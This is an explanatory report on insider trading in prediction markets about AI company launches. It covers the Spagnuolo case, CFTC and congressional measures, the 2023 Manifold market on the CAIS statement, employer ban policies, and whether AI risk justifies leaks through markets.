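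The jurisdiction argument depends on where people are, because the Commodity Exchange Act's swap provisions apply abroad only if the activity has a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce or effect on it. *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* (Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin, 2026) compares the case with *US v. Phillips*, which a federal appeals court decided in September 2025. Phillips, a British hedge fund manager, held an option that would pay out if the dollar fell to a set level against the South African rand. He sold hundreds of millions of dollars to push it to that level. He acted entirely abroad, but Morgan Stanley, an American bank, had to pay $20 million as a result. The appeals court held that a jury could find this connection sufficient.

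Prosecutors haven't alleged that any of the people who traded with Spagnuolo were in the United States, and Polymarket's offshore venue bars Americans. They say that a team mainly in New York decided which contracts to list, and that some of the computers validating the trades were in the United States. The trial court in *Phillips* had ruled that the location of computer servers was not a sufficient connection to the United States. Goldstein and colleagues think the government's strongest argument may be the harm to Google, an American company, but no court has tested that argument.

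This defence would hardly help an engineer who trades from San Francisco. An employee in the London office of an American AI company would be in much the same position as Spagnuolo. Goldstein and colleagues expect prosecutors to have particular difficulty with a foreign resident who takes information from a foreign company. That description would fit an engineer at a French AI company who trades from Paris.

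No ruling on Spagnuolo's motion appears to have followed by early December 2026. Google had placed him on leave by September.

### Federal rules and bills

In October 2026 the CFTC tried to settle the swap question by proposing to add event contracts to its definition of a swap (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). A companion rule excludes licensed sportsbooks, which partly answers the complaint that a broad definition would cover every bet. If adopted, the new definition would help prosecutors in future cases, though courts could still decide that it goes further than the Act allows. It would probably come too late to settle the argument about Spagnuolo's trades in 2025.

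A separate rule, which the agency finalised in November, requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities. The new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). It should make it easier to link suspicious accounts on CFTC-supervised exchanges to lab employees, but it is unlikely to help much in identifying the owners of anonymous wallets on Polymarket's offshore venue, where the suspicious OpenAI bets took place.

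The agency's other steps have less to do with company staff. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the agency's enforcement division issued an advisory on prediction markets in February 2026, after an exchange had closed two inside-information cases against its own members. In June the agency proposed a rule on the kinds of event contracts that exchanges may list. The proposal covers the contracts' subjects, such as gaming, not who may trade them.

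Congress has focused on bets about war and bets by its own members. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would bar contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war or an individual's death. It was the first bill on prediction markets to pass either chamber (Grigera Naón, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, 2026). The Stop Lawmakers From Predicting Act, which would bar members of Congress from betting on policy and elections, passed a House committee five to four in June (Ripon Advance, *Steil, Hinson pass their Stop Lawmakers from Predicting Act through committee*, 2026). Neither bill addresses employees who bet on their own companies' products, so a case against an AI company's employee would still rest on general fraud law.

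### A stake in the outcome

Suppose the engineer with 1,000 Yes shares finds a fault on 30 May that would take a week to fix. Reporting it would push the launch past the 31 May deadline and cost the engineer the $1,000 payout. A colleague with 1,000 No shares would have an incentive to find a reason to delay, because missing the deadline would pay them $1,000.

That sum would tempt few well-paid engineers, but the suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser launch were far larger in total, and Spagnuolo's alleged bets were larger still. Nobody can win more than other people are willing to lose, so contracts on obscure products offer little reward for sabotage. The reward grows as more people bet.

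There appears to be no public case of an AI company employee delaying or rushing a launch to win a bet. It would be hard to detect, because launches slip for many legitimate reasons and a request for another week of testing looks the same whatever the motive. Letting staff bet could do damage even if everyone behaved well, because a manager who heard that a model was unsafe to release might wonder whether the tester had bet on a delay.

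Bets on a company's deadlines create different incentives from the shares and bonuses its employees already receive. Company shares usually gain value when the whole business does well, so their owner has a reason to worry about a faulty launch. A deadline contract pays according to the date alone. A No share pays its owner when the company misses its target, an incentive that employers rarely want to create. The employer also chooses how much stock to give its staff, but it can't see what they hold in a Polymarket wallet.

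Betting also gives staff a reason to look for secrets they don't need for their work. The law firm Debevoise observes that the case against Spagnuolo relies heavily on the allegation that he opened internal data and then traded. An engineer at an AI company could search another team's launch calendar, or offer a colleague a share of the profits for a tip. Debevoise recommends that companies restrict and log access to sensitive data before a release. Those precautions make collaboration harder, since people who work on different parts of a model often need to share information.

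### If the employer gave permission

Defenders of insider trading can reply that confidentiality is a private matter. The agreement protects the employer, so the employer can waive it. Hanson's proposal to let each firm decide would allow this. The main exception is information that belongs partly to someone else. For example, a phone maker that plans to build the new model into its products may have its own confidentiality agreement with the AI company, which the AI company can't waive.

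Permission from the lab would also remove most of the criminal case. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court approved the misappropriation theory for stock trading. It explained that traders do not deceive the source of their information if they tell the source about the planned trade. The CFTC modelled Rule 180.1 on the securities rule at issue in that case, so an employee who traded openly under a company policy would have a strong defence. A manager's private approval might not be enough.

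Other legal risks would remain. Rule 180.1 also forbids misleading statements about important facts, so a company that publicly promised a May launch while its staff bet against that date could be violating it. An employer's permission would not excuse someone who delayed a launch to win a bet, or override Polymarket's and Kalshi's bans on trading by people who can influence the result.

The conflict of interest would remain, and would probably spread, because more employees would have a financial stake in the outcome. A company could try to limit permission to people who know the launch date but can't change it, such as a translator working on the announcement. However, the people who know most about a launch, and earliest, are often those who decide when it happens. Excluding them would lose much of the forecasting benefit, and the company would still need to stop them from tipping off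 colleagues who were allowed to trade. Few AI companies are likely to think this worthwhile, since they would have to pay for enforcement while everyone, including their competitors, could use the better forecast.

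## Where the two sides part

Hanson accepts that an employer may forbid its staff to trade, and his opponents can accept that an insider's trade improves a forecast. The two sides have more trouble agreeing when no real money is at stake, or when the public might need to know the insider's confidential information.

### Whether play money removes the objection

Traders on Manifold lose only play money to insiders, but a May 2023 market there still caused trouble for the people whose secret it exposed.

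The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS wanted to keep the statement quiet until its press campaign was ready. On 20 May a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew it was coming, opened three markets on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

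The May market opened at 50%, and traders who had no evidence of a new statement quickly bid it down to 10%. A user called Firstuserhere, who worked in AI, then began to buy Yes shares in bets of about 300 mana (about $3). The market had so little mana in it that each bet made the price jump, and other traders pushed it back down each time. Firstuserhere later said that he suspected at this stage that a letter was coming but didn't know the date.

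Quinesweeper started buying Yes on 21 May. CAIS privately asked him to delete the market, and he sold his shares, which lowered the price. On 23 May he asked Manifold whether it could delete markets at an organisation's request. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and suggested ways to attract less attention. Quinesweeper hid some comments, replaced his real name with a username and took the market off the public listings. Other users found this so odd that they began sharing links to the market. Manifold learned that the organisation was CAIS only after the statement came out.

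Also on 23 May, a user called Hyperion, who had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date, told two other people, and all three bet heavily on Yes. Firstuserhere recognised former colleagues among the buyers, who confirmed the date to him privately. He stopped commenting but kept buying, while other traders still believed his earlier claim that he had no inside information. A few insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, to keep the share price low. Some also filled the comments with jokes, which persuaded several users that the market was a prank.

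These tactics fooled even Manifold's top trader, Jack, who was 95% sure that someone had inside information. He noticed that Firstuserhere was paying much more for June and July shares than for May ones and concluded that the date was uncertain. On 29 May he put the chance of publication by the end of the month at 55%. CAIS published the statement the next day, and Jack lost mana because he had bet on No.

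Katja Grace, a writer on AI who had signed the statement, had heard a rumour about the hour of its release. She stayed up refreshing the page and bought Yes at 10:06, as soon as the statement appeared. Her purchase raised the price from 59% to 92%, and CAIS announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30. Her knowledge helped her trade before others, but the trade revealed nothing confidential because the statement was already public.

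Readers who commented on Manifold's account of the episode disagreed about the insiders. Some thought insider trading simply adds information to a market built to collect it. One argued that betting on a planned announcement is still a prediction, because plans sometimes fall through. Others thought a few days' notice had little value and that leaks make people share less next time. A lawyer among them found the idea of trading on secrets foreign, since lawyers who trade on a client's confidences risk a long suspension. Another reader thought anyone who had agreed to an embargo did wrong by trading, but someone who had merely heard the news from a careless friend might have done nothing wrong.

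Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, thought an early leak could have forced the organisation to publish before its press materials were ready. In his view, this would have left the public worse informed overall, even though the market improved the forecast of whether a statement would appear. Google had indexed the statement by mistake, so a trader could have found it. Manifold apologised to CAIS for the stress but expected to keep refusing to delete such markets.

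Play money removes most of the financial harm. The largest late bet that Manifold described was worth only about $1,500, and the losers had staked mana. But play money doesn't prevent the breach of confidentiality, because a rival can learn as much from a price on Manifold as from the same price on Polymarket. The insiders also hid what they knew to win more mana, even though they weren't playing for cash. The price minutes before publication was much more accurate than the original 10%, but it would have been more accurate still if the insiders had not held it down.

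### Narrow and blanket bans

OpenAI's rule is a narrow ban. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported in March that the company had recently updated its policy to cover platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi before dismissing the employee who broke it. Few of the more than 100 businesses Semafor contacted, including law firms and banks, had explicit rules at that time.

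Apple has since chosen a narrow ban too. Its policy applies even where securities law does not, according to *Apple Bans Staff Using Secrets On Prediction Markets* (2026). iTouch.hu's *Apple új tiltása az előrejelző piacokra vonatkozóan* (2026) adds that the policy covers confidential information about suppliers and partners, and binds contractors, consultants and relatives who live with an employee. Staff may still bet if they don't use confidential information.

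Other companies have gone further. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026) reports that the gunmaker Smith & Wesson bars any position in a prediction market connected to the company, and that the hard drive maker Seagate bars speculation "where Seagate is the subject". Film studios have reportedly told staff not to bet on casting, release dates or studio earnings, according to The A.V. Club's *Hollywood cracking down on industry insiders betting on Kalshi, Polymarket* (2026). A film's release date closely parallels a model's launch date.

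Banks have more reason to worry about bets on other firms, because they hold their clients' secrets. At least half of the American banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system limit personal trades on prediction markets, Haque (2026) reports in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*. Goldman Sachs forbids staff to trade contracts on specific companies, elections or financial markets, but allows those on sport and entertainment, according to PYMNTS's *Financial Firms Ban Employee Prediction Market Trading as Compliance Concerns Spread*. JPMorgan forbids only trades on confidential information, according to a bank source cited in Allwork.Space's *Wall Street Banks Crack Down On Employee Betting In Prediction Markets* (2026). The widest bans are at two hedge fund firms, which bar staff from prediction markets altogether, according to Hedgeweek's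 *Point72 and Balyasny restrict staff from trading in prediction markets*.

Unlike a blanket ban, a narrow ban depends on what the trader knew, which is hard to establish at an AI company. An engineer may overhear that testing has gone well, notice that a colleague has cancelled a holiday, and guess that a launch is near. Under a narrow ban, the engineer has to decide whether this is confidential information, and could profit from deciding that it isn't.

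The blanket ban also does the public little harm. The skilled traders who do most to correct Polymarket's prices are active in 78 markets each on average, according to figures in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, and rely mainly on public information. Barring one company's staff from contracts about that company would exclude almost none of these traders. The ban would mainly affect employees who know nothing secret and want to bet for fun.

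Neither ban stops someone who uses an anonymous wallet, and rules about shares don't help. When Intelligize's article appeared, Anthropic was considering requiring all staff who sell shares after it goes public to do so through plans fixed in advance. Intelligize points out that such a plan would not affect an employee who bets on the timing of a model release.

### What silence reveals

A narrow ban can also reveal inside information even when employees obey it. They may bet while they have no inside information but must stop once they get some, so anyone watching a known employee's account can learn something when the bets stop.

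Suppose an engineer bets on nine out of ten contracts about her company's launches when she has no inside information, and never when she has some. Observers think there is a 20% chance that she knows something about any given launch. If *k* is that chance and *s* is how often she stays out when she knows nothing, then after she stays out of a market the chance that she knows something is:

*k* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*s*)

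With *k* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.1, her silence raises the chance that she knows something from 20% to about 71%. Observers still can't tell what she knows. But a company usually sets a launch date only when the launch is fairly close, so observers may reasonably guess that a launch is coming.

Quinesweeper's sale showed that leaving a market can be just as revealing. One reader of Manifold's account argued that the site should never delete a market for reasons related to its subject, because careful observers would learn from the deletion too.

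The same reader proposed several remedies for people with secrets. One is consistent abstention, which means staying out of every market on which they could have inside information, whether or not they have any. In the formula, *s* becomes 1 and the chance stays at 20%, so abstaining reveals nothing. An employer's blanket ban has this effect for everyone it covers, as long as they obey it.

Random abstention means skipping some markets by chance, so that one more absence looks ordinary. This hides only part of the signal. If the engineer skips half the markets when she knows nothing, her silence still raises the chance that she has a secret to 33%. To hide the signal completely and keep trading, she would have to bet as often when she has a secret as when she doesn't, and in the way she would have bet without it. She would then sometimes buy shares she knew would lose, and mislead everyone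 who looked at the price.

The last remedy is a rule never to trade in or create prediction markets, adopted before there is any secret to protect. Another reader thought this too strict and suggested trading irregularly, with a personal policy of refusing every request to bet on a particular question. That would stop people from learning secrets by asking for a bet and watching the response. The first reader replied that complicated plans offer more ways to slip up, and that someone with important secrets gains little from trading anyway. This seems right for lab employees, though consistently avoiding AI contracts would protect most of their secrets and still let them bet on other subjects, such as football.

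### Restricting contracts instead of traders

In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, law professors Jonathan Macey and Luca Enriques propose shifting regulators' attention away from what traders know. People could trade on any information they had obtained and used lawfully, while employers, governments and courts would punish real breaches of confidence under existing law. Exchanges and the CFTC would refuse to list "corruption-prone event contracts", whose outcome a trader can materially influence, either personally or through others.

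Macey and Enriques draw on an old rule of insurance law. In 1774 the British Parliament made life insurance void if the buyer had no interest in the insured person's survival, because such a policy was a bet that rewarded an early death. The rule removed the incentive in advance, so no one had to prove a motive after a murder. Macey and Enriques want the same approach to contracts on a single baseball pitch, a website outage or the words a chief executive uses on an earnings call. The head of a large cryptocurrency exchange once read out the entire list of words people had bet on.

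An exchange could overcome the presumption against listing such contracts with safeguards that removed the trader's influence, such as position limits or a ban on certain participants. It could also argue that the stakes were trivial, or that businesses needed the contract to protect themselves against a risk. Matthew Turk, John Holden and Todd Haugh, whose paper Macey and Enriques cite, would instead leave such contracts on the market and punish manipulation aggressively afterwards.

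Macey and Enriques doubt that insider trading is common enough to justify anything broader. They cite a screen that classed 967 of about 1.72 million Polymarket accounts as likely insiders. The screen that flagged 1,950 accounts used different criteria. The 967 accounts made about 0.2% of all trades by value, and insider activity appeared in 6% of markets. But we can infer little about markets on AI launches from an average over all markets, because they could easily be among that 6%.

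They think that most leaks into a prediction market do no harm beyond the breach of confidence itself, and that the resulting price movement is what the market is meant to produce. However, they accept that insider trading in contracts on corporate events, such as a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, can damage a company in the same way as insider trading in its shares. These contracts may deserve the same scrutiny as shares. A model launch is a corporate event too, so their general tolerance of informed trading offers little support for an engineer who bets on one.

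It is less clear whether exchanges should list contracts on launch dates at all. A launch depends on more people than a chief executive's choice of words does, and delaying a launch costs the company far more than changing a few words. But a few managers can set the date, and a tester can delay it. A contract on whether OpenAI will release a model by 31 May is therefore easier to corrupt than one on whether any company's model will pass a difficult test by 2030. If exchanges dropped the first kind and kept the second, the public would lose some short-term warning about products but keep the forecasts that are more useful for planning.

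Removing a contract has a drawback that banning some traders does not, because it also prevents trades by outsiders who have worked out the answer from public clues. Removal would work only where regulators can enforce it. Manifold's users could still open such markets, and Polymarket's offshore venue could keep contracts that an American exchange had dropped.

One compromise is to write the exclusion into the contract. For example, a Kalshi contract on Tesla's quarterly production bars anyone who holds inside information, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies*. The market still produces a forecast, but enforcing the rule again requires proving what a trader knew, which is difficult. Macey and Enriques would also let exchanges ban employees from contracts tied to their employers, so their proposal is compatible with a blanket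 ban.

### Whether AI risk justifies a leak

Macey and Enriques want to exclude contracts that strongly tempt people to reveal confidential information. Some people who worry about AI risk see that temptation as useful. They argue that the public and policymakers need to know what is happening inside AI companies, and that markets can lead insiders to reveal this when they would otherwise stay silent. One suggestion is to subsidise the most important markets.

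The argument for trading on dangerous capabilities is stronger than the one for leaking launch dates, because a government could act on early news of such a capability. But a prediction market is poorly suited to this kind of secret. Suppose a lab finds that an unreleased model can help plan a biological attack, and tells nobody. A contract on the discovery needs a public fact to settle it. If the lab never publishes the result, the contract will probably resolve No, and an employee who bought Yes will lose money despite being right. The employee profits only if the secret comes out before the deadline, and so has a reason to leak it.

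Contracts on the worst outcomes have an even more basic flaw. A Yes share in human extinction can never pay its owner, since nobody would be left to collect, so the price will tend to be too low however much insiders know. Manifold's defenders reply that people who play for prestige have less reason to care about the payout, but extinction would also leave nobody to recognize a correct forecast. A contract on a smaller disaster could pay out, but it might also reward somebody for causing the disaster.

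Disclosure can also do harm. News that a lab has made a breakthrough could push rivals to hurry, and details of a dangerous capability could help people who want to misuse it. Managers who expected leaks might withhold test results from more employees, including those who look for safety problems. The profits might also go largely to the labs' staff, who have the best information and access to the best AI trading tools.

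An employee with a safety concern can instead report it openly. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). A named person can explain what went wrong, produce evidence and answer questions. They can also choose their audience, for example by giving dangerous details only to a regulator. A trader can't do any of this through a price. When a contract jumps from 10% to 40%, outsiders can't tell whether a frightened researcher, a gambler or a prankster moved it, as users of the extinction statement market discovered.

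The main advantage of signaling a danger through market prices is anonymity. An employee who speaks openly may lose their job, and an open report can breach a confidentiality agreement just as a trade can. But an anonymous message to a regulator or journalist offers similar protection, conveys far more information, and leaves the sender with no profit to explain. Public interest in AI risk is therefore a much stronger reason to protect employees who report dangers than to let them bet.

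### Some hard cases

A lab researcher who bets that AI will reach some milestone by 2035 usually draws on general expertise, which no employer owns. The distinction is less clear when the forecast relies on the employer's unpublished work. Ropes & Gray's *prediction markets and your compliance program* (2026) describes a similar case at an investment company, where an employee uses the firm's own analysis to bet on a geopolitical event. The analysis contains no secret information about any particular share, but it makes the employee's bet better informed. A researcher who has read published papers is in a safer position than one who has seen the results of an unannounced training run.

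Employees who bet on a rival lab can have inside information, even though they owe the rival no duty. An engineer may learn a rival's plans from a chip supplier that serves both companies, which is the kind of information Apple's rule covers. The engineer's own company can also decide the outcome. If a contract is on whether a rival will have the top-ranked model at the end of June, someone who knows that their own lab will release a better one on 28 June has inside information about that contract.

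In the table, the mana bet and the Metaculus forecast both concern the employee's own lab. The second column follows Hanson's view.

| Case | Let insiders trade | Narrow ban | Blanket ban | Restrict contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date known from work | Allowed unless the employer forbids it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Exchanges might not list it; a breach of confidence remains punishable |
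| Long-range AI forecast from general expertise | Allowed | Allowed if it uses no confidential results | Allowed unless the contract is about the employer | Allowed; few traders could control the outcome |
| Bet on a rival lab | Allowed | Allowed without confidential information from any source | Usually allowed; Goldman's wider rule would forbid it | Allowed on lawful information if exchanges list the contract |
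| Mana bet | Allowed unless the employer forbids it | Forbidden if it uses secrets and the rule covers play money | Forbidden if the rule covers play money | Low stakes favour listing; confidentiality still applies |
| Unpaid Metaculus forecast | Allowed unless the employer forbids it | Probably not a trade, but confidentiality still applies | Probably not a trade, but confidentiality still applies | No contract to remove; confidentiality still applies |
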